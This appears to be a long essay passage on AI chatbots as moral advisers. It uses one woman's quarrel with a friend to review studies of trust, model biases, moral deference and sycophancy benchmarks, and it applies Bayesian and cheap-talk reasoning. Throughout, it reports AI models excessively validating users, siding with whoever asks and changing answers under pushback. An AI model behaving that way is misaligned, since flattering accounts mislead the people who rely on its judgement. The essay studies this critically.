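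People rate an adviser lower once they know it is artificial. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four experiments with 2,604 participants in total. In the first two, British adults read identical advice from either a human expert or an AI system. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future and blamed people more for following its advice. Even when participants agreed with the AI, they expected to agree with it less next time than they would with a human, so they seemed to treat its good advice as a fluke.

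Participants also had less trust in advisers, whether human or artificial, who gave advice based on *utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, counting each person equally. They expected AI systems to give such advice more often than humans. In one dilemma, an engineer must choose between a week of building houses for charity and a week with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. A utilitarian adviser recommends building the houses. The distrust disappeared in this case once the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, but some remained when the adviser recommended killing one person as a means of saving others. The pattern may not hold for every chatbot. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people facing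 severe dilemmas credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice.

Myers and Everett's most useful finding for Nora's case is that agreement with participants' own views predicted trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was human. Participants gave their views before they saw any advice, and the researchers then assigned the advice at random, so it was largely chance whether an adviser agreed with them. A chatbot that sides with its user may therefore make up for the trust it loses by being a machine.

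A reader can think that a particular answer is good and also that its source is generally unreliable, because these are separate judgements. Landes and colleagues measured both in the same people. Participants rated the quality of the advice about the same whether it was labelled as coming from a human philosopher or from ChatGPT, yet they rated the philosopher as more reliable. Their own answers to the dilemmas followed the advice regardless of the label. Somebody may therefore be sincere in saying she would never trust a chatbot on moral questions and still be influenced by its answer.

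Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found both tendencies in one experiment. On the most distressing dilemmas, such as the bridge, people agreed more with justifications by models from the GPT-3.5 family than with those by humans. But they agreed less with whatever they believed an AI had written. They were often wrong about the source, identifying it correctly only 64% of the time for one model and 71% for its successor. The team did not control what participants believed, so some may have disliked a justification first and then attributed it to a machine. Myers and Everett avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

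The distrust also depends on which human the AI is compared with. In the charity lottery described earlier, people who had talked to a chatbot trusted it far more than others trusted a fellow participant. These moral experiments usually compared the AI with an expert. Nora would probably otherwise ask a sister or a colleague, and none of these results suggest that she would trust the chatbot less than them.

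### The models' own leanings

If people adopt an AI's verdicts without examining the reasons, they will also adopt any consistent slant in those verdicts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for such slants by giving several models and 285 US adults the same 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting, even where acting would do more good.

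A second experiment, with 490 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so reversing the wording could reverse their advice. Humans and GPT-4o did not show this tendency. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the work also covered dilemmas from Reddit. In a separate study, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

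Suppose Nora asks a model with the second fault, "Should I write to Tess?" It leans towards no, and she doesn't write. If she asks, "Should I leave Tess alone?", it leans towards no again, which now means that she should write. Omission bias would favour not writing in both cases. Nora would find it hard to notice either bias from a single conversation, because she sees only the answer to the question she asked. She could ask the question the other way round and see whether the advice changes. Developers have released many models since these tests, and the biases may have shrunk or changed.

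These slants are separate from sycophancy and can work against it. A model with an altruistic slant might advise Nora to apologise even though she hopes to hear that she needn't.

### Is it wrong to defer if the adviser is right?

So far the worry has been that the advice might be bad. Some philosophers think that moral deference is defective even when the advice is correct. The best-known version of the argument comes from Alison Hills, and it runs roughly as follows:

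1. A person can come to know that an act was wrong because a reliable adviser told her so.
2. Knowing that an act was wrong is different from understanding why. Someone who understands why can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in similar cases.
3. An adviser's verdict can pass on the knowledge, but it can't by itself pass on the understanding.
4. Acting well requires more than doing the right thing. It means doing it for the reasons that make it right, which takes understanding.
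5. So a person who merely defers lacks something that matters morally, even if her adviser is right.

Imagine that a chatbot correctly tells Nora that she owes Tess an apology, and she writes one because it said so. When Tess rings and asks what she is sorry for, Nora can't say. Nora has done the right thing, but Tess might reasonably feel that she hasn't really received an apology. And the next time Nora has to choose between a grievance and a promise, she will need to ask the chatbot again.

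The contrast with other subjects makes the argument attractive. People readily believe a physicist about exotic phases of matter without checking. But as Landes and colleagues note, it seems odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says it is. Other critics of deference add that it slows a person's moral growth or makes her choices less authentically her own.

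Paulina Sliwa defends moral advice against this line of thought. People often ask friends whether they are being unfair or owe someone an explanation. Nobody finds this strange, and often it is the best thing they could do. Somebody who is angry or has a stake in the outcome has good reason to doubt her own judgement, and asking a clear-headed friend shows that she cares about getting it right. On this view, the meat example seems odd because the question is so contested, and it is hard to see why the friend's word should settle it. That doesn't show that anything is wrong with moral advice in general.

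The disagreement is largely about whether acting well requires understanding. Sliwa's side can say that someone acts well if they want to do right, find out from a reliable source what that is, and do it. If Nora knows that her anger is distorting her view and takes a wise friend's word that she should apologise, that seems more admirable than trusting her own bad judgement. Hills can accept that deferring is sometimes the best option and still say that something is missing. That seems right in Nora's case, because an apology is supposed to express an understanding of what one did. Hills's point is less persuasive for something like returning a lost wallet, where the owner mainly wants the wallet back.

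Neither position offers much support for asking a chatbot to judge a quarrel. Hills grants that the adviser is right, and Sliwa's defence works best for an adviser who is reliable and well placed to judge. A chatbot that has only one side of the story, and whose answer may depend on how the user phrased the question, often meets neither condition. If it wrongly tells Nora she wasn't at fault, she gains neither understanding nor knowledge.

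If Nora asks "Was I wrong?", she can accept the verdict without understanding it. Asking "What am I missing?" gets her considerations that she has to weigh herself, such as how Tess might have felt when she looked for Nora at the ceremony. Hills's argument clearly favours the second question. The adviser's reliability also matters less there, because a point can be good even if its source is unreliable. Sliwa's defence is more favourable to "Was I wrong?", at least when Nora asks a mutual friend who was at the wedding.

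Asking the chatbot what she is missing doesn't fully solve the problem. The chatbot can still choose considerations that all favour Nora, or state them so confidently that they amount to a verdict. It also can't remind her of phone calls she hasn't told it about.

### Machines designed to give moral advice

Before ChatGPT existed, philosophers had designed artificial moral advisers on paper, and a few researchers had built simple ones. An early system called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist scored possible responses against four duties, which were respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just, and the system derived a rule from the scores that reproduced the ethicist's verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers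 who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say.

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's 2018 proposal avoids the need to pick one expert's morality. They start from the *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. No human can be one, but they suggest that an AI system could come closer by gathering the relevant facts and telling users which option best fits the moral principles they have chosen. The system could still disagree with a user, because a person's principles and her wishes can conflict. If Nora had told the adviser that she takes promises very seriously, it would have to point out that she had broken one.

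Under the proposal, users still defer to the adviser on how their principles apply, which is often the hard part. The proposal also can't correct bad principles. Myers and Everett object that much of an artificial adviser's appeal is its impartiality, which is lost if it only repeats what the user already thinks.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer a *Socratic assistant*, named after Socrates, who taught by asking questions. It would ask users what they mean, whether their beliefs fit together and what evidence they have, and leave the conclusion to them. This answers Hills's worry more directly, because users have to do the reasoning that produces understanding. Landes and colleagues' third study also gives a practical reason to prefer it. If people adopt a verdict whether or not good reasons come with it, adding reasons may do little to make them think, but they can't adopt the assistant's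 verdict if it doesn't give one.

Answering questions takes effort, and many people who ask "Was I wrong?" just want an answer. Questions can also lead a person to a conclusion as surely as a verdict can, if they are chosen with one in mind. But a Socratic assistant would have one clear advantage for someone in Nora's position. It could ask whether Tess had tried to get in touch before the wedding, so Nora could still leave out the phone calls deliberately but not by oversight.

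## Telling excessive agreement from deserved support

Suppose the chatbot tells Nora, "You were right to stay away." Given Tess's two phone calls and the reading Nora had promised, that is too generous. But if Tess had never called and Nora had promised nothing, the same sentence could be a fair judgement. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the case warrants, so nobody can tell from its wording alone.

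### Politeness, empathy and plain agreement

Sycophantic replies use much of the same wording as kind ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that empathic replies often validate users and paraphrase what they said, which can comfort someone or reinforce an unchecked claim. A better detector can't distinguish these cases until somebody defines where support ends and sycophancy begins.

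Whether an answer is sycophantic depends mostly on what it endorses, rather than on how politely or warmly the chatbot phrases it. After Nora's quarrel, a chatbot could tell her, "I can see how much this hurt, and I think you owe Tess an apology." That answer is polite and warm, but it disagrees with her. It is also empathetic, because it acknowledges her hurt, which is real whether or not she was right. "Tess had it coming" is rude, yet it may be thoroughly sycophantic because it takes Nora's side.

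Researchers at Meta built an automatic grader that makes this distinction (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). The grader uses a label for each claim a user makes, such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags the reply only if the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, so agreeing with a valid claim carries no penalty. On 299 test replies, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

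Ordinary users seem to distinguish excessive agreement from deserved support less clearly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People viewed obsequiousness negatively and excitement positively. They saw uncritical agreement as neither good nor bad in itself, though it is the part most likely to mislead Nora. They also associated sycophancy with empathy.

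### Agreeing with the person instead of the words

Earlier research concentrated on factual sycophancy. For example, a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, and the researchers check whether the model agrees. They can look up the capital to determine whether agreement was warranted.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied *social sycophancy*, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies, "You did what's right for you." The reply validates the user but contradicts what they said, so a test that counted agreement with stated beliefs would miss the sycophancy. The reply also avoids the question of whether the user did something wrong, since a person can do what is right for herself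 and still wrong a friend.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, turned the idea into a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method. They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of *face*, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A chatbot can protect Nora's face by affirming her or by avoiding anything that might challenge her, and the benchmark looks for four ways of doing so:

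- *Validation* affirms her feelings or outlook, as in "Anyone would have felt betrayed."
- *Indirectness* replaces clear guidance with hedges and vague suggestions.
- *Framing* accepts her description of events. If Nora asks how to get over a betrayal, the chatbot offers tips on getting over betrayals and never asks whether this was one.
- *Moral sycophancy* takes her side in the quarrel, when it would have taken Tess's side if Tess had asked.

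On 3,027 open-ended advice questions, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. The models were indirect in 84% of replies (21% for humans) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (60% for humans).

Factual and social sycophancy don't reliably occur together. An earlier test of explicit agreement rated Gemini as more sycophantic than GPT-4o, but ELEPHANT, which measured social sycophancy, found the opposite. A chatbot that corrects Nora's mistakes about geography may still tell her what she wants to hear about Tess.

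### Cases that strain the definition

If Nora was in the right, a chatbot was right to agree with her. But it is still a bad adviser if it would have agreed whatever she had done. Sycophancy is a tendency, so researchers have to test for it across many cases, including some where the user is at fault and some where the user is blameless. Without the blameless users, a model that criticized every user would get a perfect score.

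A person in distress may need comfort first. If Nora writes in tears at two in the morning, a chatbot can reply "That sounds awful" without endorsing anything she did, and the question of an apology can wait until she has slept. ELEPHANT could still count such a reply as validation. Cheng and Yu's team accept that validation can be helpful, and give the example of a mother who asked how to be more confident in making friends and was told that her feelings were "completely normal". Comfort becomes sycophancy when the chatbot goes on to say "You did nothing wrong", or when it never gives the harder part of the answer. A test that scores single replies can detect the first problem, but it can't show whether the chatbot would have raised the apology the next morning.

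Differences in norms are a harder problem. Some people think you can skip a friend's wedding if she has revealed your debts, while others think only violence excuses missing one. If Nora and everyone she knows belong to the first group, raters from the second will call a chatbot's agreement with her excessive, even though her own community would call it accurate.

ELEPHANT reduces this problem by asking models to judge both sides of the same conflict. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones in which the forum had cleared the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's side. Each model then judged both versions, using only the forum's labels for "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong". The researchers argue that a judge's norms, whatever they are, should favour one side of the conflict.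 On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for one of Meta's Llama models, with GPT-5 at 22%.

The argument fails for disputes in which nobody did much wrong. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. A sensible person could answer no to both. The mother's version also calls it a "much-needed night" out, and new details like that can fairly change a verdict. So some of the 48% is probably not sycophancy. Testing both sides is still better than testing one, because a model can't do well just by sharing the raters' norms.

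### The audit of eleven models

The most widely quoted figures come from the *Science* paper, which also includes experiments on how such replies affect people. Its authors gave 11,587 prompts to the same 11 models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They measured the *action endorsement rate*, which counts only answers that clearly affirm or clearly don't affirm what the user did or plans to do:

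$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{affirming answers}}{\text{affirming answers} + \text{non-affirming answers}}$$

The prompts came in three sets. The paper reports that on 3,027 open advice questions, models affirmed users' actions "48% more" than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, models affirmed the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as falsely claiming to have posted some documents, the rate was 47%.

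Most readers will take the paper's headline, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", as a ratio, but the gap on the advice questions is in percentage points. Humans endorsed the action in 39% of their clear answers, so 49% more would be about 58%. The 11 models averaged about 87%, according to the counts in a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. The "48%" reported for these questions is therefore a gap of 48 percentage points, and the models' rate was more than twice the human one. The 49 may be an average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), although the harmful-action set had no human answers to compare with.

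However, the main measure left out most answers. Human labellers could reliably tell clear approval from clear disapproval, but they often disagreed about whether an answer was neutral or quietly approving, so the team excluded such answers. On the advice questions, this removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. If every answer is included, the preprint's counts work out to clear approval in about 25% of the models' answers and 12% of the humans'. The ratio is still about two to one, but these counts don't show chatbots approving of nearly everything.

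The counts also show a larger difference in clear disapproval, which appeared in 19% of all the humans' answers but only about 3% of the models'. Someone who takes a bad plan to a chatbot may not be praised for it, but is much less likely to hear an objection than someone who asks a person.

The harmful-action result calls for the same caution. Across all answers, the models clearly endorsed about one statement in ten. GPT-5's 57% rate is based on only 502 of more than 6,400 answers, and the model clearly endorsed only 4% of the statements across the whole set. The statements are single sentences cut from Reddit posts, and some already express regret. One person recalls that they "stupidly thought" they could copy a supervisor's signature onto a document.

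### Reddit as a standard

The 51% figure comes from a test in which the models had to reply with only the forum's label. When they could answer freely, they affirmed the poster in 56% of their clear answers. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers picked posts whose top-voted comment blamed the poster. Individual readers of the same posts would surely disagree with that comment sometimes, so the 51-point difference overstates the gap between a chatbot and a typical person.

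The standard works well in clear cases. One poster found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human commenter wrote that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the poster was not at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable", which is hard to defend by any norms. In closer cases the verdict reflects one forum's mostly American views, though Cheng and Lee's team report that judgements from paid online workers led to similar results.

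A rate of 51% is also about what random guessing would produce, so nobody could tell from these posts alone whether a model flatters its users or judges quarrels badly. ELEPHANT's paired stories separate the two, and they suggest that flattery in 2025 was severe in some models and modest in others.

### Anthropic's much lower figures

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships, rates that look reassuring compared with the numbers above. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38%, but Anthropic focused its retraining on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total.

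Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the rest. Anthropic suggests this as one reason why relationship advice was more often sycophantic, since users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere. But if pushback raises the sycophancy rate by nine percentage points, six points more pushback adds only about half a point to the rate for relationship advice. Most of the excess must come from something else, perhaps from hearing only one side of the story.

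The two sets of figures measure different things. Anthropic's classifier rated whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly, so a conversation could score badly even if Claude endorsed no action. Anthropic's percentages cover every guidance conversation, including many in which there was probably little to agree or disagree about. The Stanford team dropped unclear answers and chose many prompts from people who had behaved badly. The choice of denominator matters a lot. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clearly approved in 79% of its clear answers to the advice questions, and in 18% of all its answers to them. Both figures are correct, but neither is comparable with Anthropic's 9%.

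After the retraining, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. The older Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic measured the improvement with a stress test, in which the new model had to continue real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had already been sycophantic, so the result doesn't mean that the 25% fell to 12 or 13%. The conversations came from people who had chosen to send feedback. If some were included because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, the selection biased the test against that model. Anthropic also graded its own product, mostly with another Claude model. The improvement may well be real, but outsiders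 have little evidence of how large it is in ordinary use.

### What independent tests found in 2026

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran ELEPHANT on four newer models in April and May 2026. Researchers usually test models through an *API*, a channel meant for software developers, while someone like Nora uses the website or app. Klem and Peters tested both. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as sycophantic, first for the website or app and then for the API. The last column gives the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides.

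| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96 / 96 | 92 / 75 | 93 / 63 | 45 / 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 / 82 | 64 / 33 | 60 / 45 | 38 / 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 / 74 | 61 / 39 | 59 / 63 | 21 / 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90 / 89 | 46 / 40 | 63 / 62 | 43 / 82 |

The first three columns are probably too high. GPT-4o did the scoring, and when two people checked a sample, they often disagreed with it. On the replies where the two people agreed with each other, they found framing sycophancy in 30% and GPT-4o found it in 52%. The last column is more reliable because it depends only on the model's two verdicts, not on a scorer. By that measure, the API versions from OpenAI (20%, down from 22%), Google (11%, down from 15%) and Anthropic (22%, up from 15%) did about as well as their 2025 predecessors. The consumer versions of all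 three did much worse than the API versions. If the same was true in 2025, the *Science* audit understated the sycophancy ordinary users were getting.

DeepSeek's consumer version did far better than its API. Product-level instructions are a more likely explanation than culture, though the study couldn't isolate any single cause. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may favour consistent judgements, but that can hardly explain a difference between two versions run by the same company.

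Such figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model partway through the data collection. Rates also vary widely between models. In Bhattacharjee and Sheynin's test of 14 models, which used messages written to elicit agreement, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%.

### Where the excess comes from

One cause of excessive agreement is the effort to make chatbots friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer and tested them on consequential tasks. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Performance suffered most when users expressed vulnerability, which is worrying because those users have the best claim to a warm reply. The warm versions were also 40% more likely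 to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026). Warmth and sycophancy are different, but training for one can evidently increase the other. False beliefs are easier to score than quarrels, so the size of the effect on a question like Nora's is uncertain.

Human preferences are a more commonly suspected cause, but recent evidence makes them seem less responsible. In the collections of human choices that ELEPHANT examined, preferred answers were only slightly more validating than rejected ones (38% against 33% for advice questions). Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in three collections, the preferred and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The 59% is almost the same as the 60% in the earlier example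 of how training magnifies a slight preference. But in many of these choices, the user's claim was valid and the agreeable answer was right.

Invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters are closest to Nora's case. For these claims, visitors voting on a public website favored the agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In a collection from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, people slightly favored the less agreeable answer. A developer can therefore get quite different lessons about flattery from human feedback, depending on whom it asks and how.

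The risk remains when an AI grader replaces the human raters. The Meta team had a Claude model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without any mention of sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". The team then trained a small model repeatedly, each time with instructions that stressed either one of 20 values or its opposite. Stressing the value increased inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by an average of 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked those values because they expected them to cause this problem, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. The result matters for retraining like Anthropic's, where much depends on how the grader's written principles describe kindness.

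Sycophancy can also increase after training, when a chatbot receives information about its user. Many assistants store a profile or earlier conversations and feed them to the model along with each new question. Bhattacharjee's team simulated this with invented users. A one-paragraph profile placed directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so the models were apparently responding to the match between the profile and the message. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

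The way users wrote made a bigger difference than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose authors seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those whose authors seemed open to it. All these messages were artificial and designed to draw out agreement, so the figures don't show how often memory features mislead real users.

Background information doesn't have to make a chatbot more agreeable either. Opus 4.7 used what the user had said earlier to give a franker answer about the anxious texts. If Nora's chatbot has a record that she was looking forward to giving a reading at Tess's wedding, it could use this to sympathise with her over what she missed, or to ask what happened to the promise.

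## What an adviser's agreement is worth as evidence

If a chatbot tells everyone they were right, its agreement shouldn't change Nora's mind at all. If it says so only to people who really were right, she can stop worrying. Actual chatbots fall somewhere in between, and a short calculation shows how much their agreement should count as evidence.

### How far "you were right" should move Nora

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so 75% becomes 3 to 1. Nora starts with her odds of having been in the right and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio compares how often the chatbot affirms people who were in the right with how often it affirms people who were in the wrong:

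$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{affirms})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{affirms})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{affirms} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{affirms} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If Nora has no idea who was at fault, her odds of being in the right start at 1 to 1. This example assumes that the chatbot affirms 90% of people who were in the right and 51% of people who were in the wrong, with the second figure taken from the *Science* audit by Cheng and colleagues. The chatbot's agreement then multiplies Nora's odds by 0.90/0.51, or about 1.8, so she should now be 64% sure that she was right.

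But suppose she thinks the chatbot affirms only 10% of people in the wrong, as a frank friend might. Then her ratio is 9 and her belief rises to 90%. She reasons correctly from that assumption, and the extra 26 points come entirely from underestimating how often the chatbot affirms people who are in the wrong.

Criticism from the same chatbot deserves more weight than its praise. If every answer either affirms or criticises, the chatbot criticises 49% of people in the wrong and 10% of people in the right. Criticism is therefore 4.9 times as likely if she was wrong, and it should lower her belief that she was right from 50% to 17%.

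The 90% was an assumption, but measurements exist for some older models. In *Social Sycophancy* (2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 Reddit posts whose top comment cleared the poster and 2,000 whose top comment blamed them. The models had to answer with one of the forum's two labels. The ratios in the last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

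| Model | Affirms people in the right | Affirms people in the wrong | Weight of praise | Weight of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 52% | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85% | 45% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 65% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53% | 18% | 2.9 | 1.7 |

GPT-4o's praise is about as strong as evidence as the example assumed, and its criticism is even stronger, because it hardly ever blamed people whom Reddit had cleared. Gemini blamed almost half of the people Reddit had cleared, so its praise is stronger evidence than its criticism. Trusting criticism over praise therefore makes sense only with an adviser that seldom criticises blameless people, and ordinary users cannot look up these error rates.

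### Asking again

Nora might ask the chatbot the same question in three separate chats and hear each time that she was right. If the answers were independent, she could multiply her odds by 1.8 three times, raising the probability that she was right to 85%. Five such answers would raise it to 94%.

A chatbot's repeated answers to the same question are far from independent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, put 2,939 Reddit dilemmas to four models three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96% of cases, and even DeepSeek V3 did so in 87%. If a chatbot repeats its verdict 96% of the time whether or not the user was right, the likelihood ratio for its second answer is 0.96/0.96, or 1, so Nora should still be at 64% however many times she asks.

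When a chatbot judges a conflict inconsistently by clearing both people, it tends to do so again if asked again. Klem and Peters submitted both sides of each conflict to the consumer apps three times. In 91% of cases, the app either cleared both people all three times or never cleared both.

A different company's chatbot is a better second opinion. Pairs of models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed on 71% of dilemmas on average, choosing from five verdicts. But all models learn from much of the same text and would read the same account from Nora, so they will often make the same mistake. Suppose that once one model has affirmed somebody, a second does so 92% of the time if the person was right and 70% if they were wrong. The second model's agreement then has a ratio of 1.3 (92/70) and raises the probability that Nora was right from 64% to 70%. If she treated the two opinions as independent,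 she would put it at 76%.

The way a user asks also changes what an answer is worth. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dilemma in the third person, without changing the facts, changed 27% of verdicts. Removing the instruction to give a verdict had a larger effect. In a sample of 1,200 texts, the models blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, and in 9% when they saw only the dilemma. The 9% is rough, because another model sorted the free-form answers and human checkers often disagreed about the exact category. Still, most people ask chatbots in this free-form way. If Nora's chatbot doesn't blame her, she has learned little, because it probably wouldn't have blamed her anyway.

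### Hearing one side

The chatbot judges Nora's account of what happened, but the calculation so far has treated it as judging the events themselves. Its reliance on her account can make its agreement worthless as evidence, even if the chatbot is perfectly candid.

Suppose a candid chatbot affirms 90% of people whose accounts show them in the right and 10% of people whose accounts show them in the wrong. But half of the people in the wrong leave out the incriminating facts, as Nora left out the phone calls. The chatbot will affirm 90% of that half and 10% of the rest, or 50% of everyone in the wrong. People in the right are then 1.8 times as likely to be affirmed as people in the wrong, the same ratio as for the sycophantic chatbot in the first example. If the chatbot is sycophantic and half of the people in the wrong also leave out those facts, it affirms about 70% of people in the wrong.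 The ratio falls to 1.3, and Nora should raise her confidence that she was in the right only from 50% to 56%.

The audit's 51% probably misses most of this problem, because the sample included only posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Anyone who edited their story well enough to fool the forum would have been cleared, and therefore excluded.

Nora can partly correct for leaving out the phone calls, since she knows about them, but not for things she never knew, such as why Tess told the other guests about the debts.

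### Yes-men

Economists studied agreeable advisers long before chatbots existed. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Canice Prendergast, 1993) showed that an employer can create them by accident, even if nobody involved is vain or cowardly.

A boss wants to know some number, such as how many wedding guests will need a seat on the coach. An employee can estimate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his figure. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that because nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to her own rougher estimate. This encourages effort, because a careful figure is more likely to be near hers than a careless one. But if the employee has some idea of what she thinks, he can earn more by shifting his answer towards it.

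Suppose he finds that 40 guests need a seat but reports 50 because he has heard that she expects 60. If she treats his 50 as an independent finding and averages it with her 60, she books 55 seats. With his honest figure, she would have booked 50. She has counted her own opinion twice, and she can't correct for this unless she knows how much he had heard. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to drop such incentives and accept less effort in return for honest reports.

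People who rate chatbot answers are in much the same position as the boss. If they have only Nora's account and their own impression of it, they can reward a reply only for matching that impression. Nora also tends to reveal her opinion when she describes the quarrel. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as a model treating a user's stated belief as stronger evidence than it is. If models do something similar with quarrels, Nora's opinion influences the answer, and she counts it twice if she then treats the answer as independent support.

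### What a biased adviser can still convey

Prendergast explains where a bias towards agreement can come from. An older theory deals with how much a listener can still learn from an adviser whose bias she knows about. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier work on such problems into two kinds. In one, speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie, which roughly fits Nora's account to the chatbot. In the other, called *cheap talk*, speakers can say anything at no direct cost, which is closer to the chatbot's reply.

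According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can reveal everything and be believed, but if their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where their interests partly align.

Suppose a friend knows exactly how far Nora was in the right, on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 1 (entirely right), with every value equally likely beforehand. Nora wants to believe the true value. The friend wants her to believe something 0.12 higher, to spare her feelings. If Nora took exact figures at face value, he would add 0.12 to each one. Nora knows this, so she can't trust exact figures from him. She can still believe him if he says something vaguer.

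*Truthful AI Advisors (2026)* applies the theory to language models and works out these vaguer messages. With a bias of 0.12, Nora can believe only two. The first means that the truth is below 0.26, so she estimates 0.13, the middle of that range. The second means that it is above 0.26, so she estimates 0.63. If the truth is exactly 0.26, the friend would like her to estimate 0.38 (0.26 + 0.12), which is halfway between 0.13 and 0.63, so he has no reason to prefer either message. He does better with the first message when the truth is lower and with the second when it is higher, so Nora can believe both.

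The smaller the friend's bias, the more detail he can convey. He can send seven distinct messages if his bias is 0.01, four if it is 0.04 and three if it is 0.08. Once it reaches 0.25, nothing he says is informative.

"You were badly wrong" narrows the truth to about a quarter of the scale, while "you weren't badly wrong" leaves the other three quarters open. Criticism is therefore more informative than praise under cheap talk, as it is with the likelihood ratios.

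In this theory, a listener gets less detail from a biased adviser but isn't fooled, because she knows the size of the bias and allows for it. The comparison with chatbots is weakest here, because Nora doesn't know how large her chatbot's bias is, and a chatbot whose training made it agreeable may not be choosing its messages strategically.

### Many rounds of agreement

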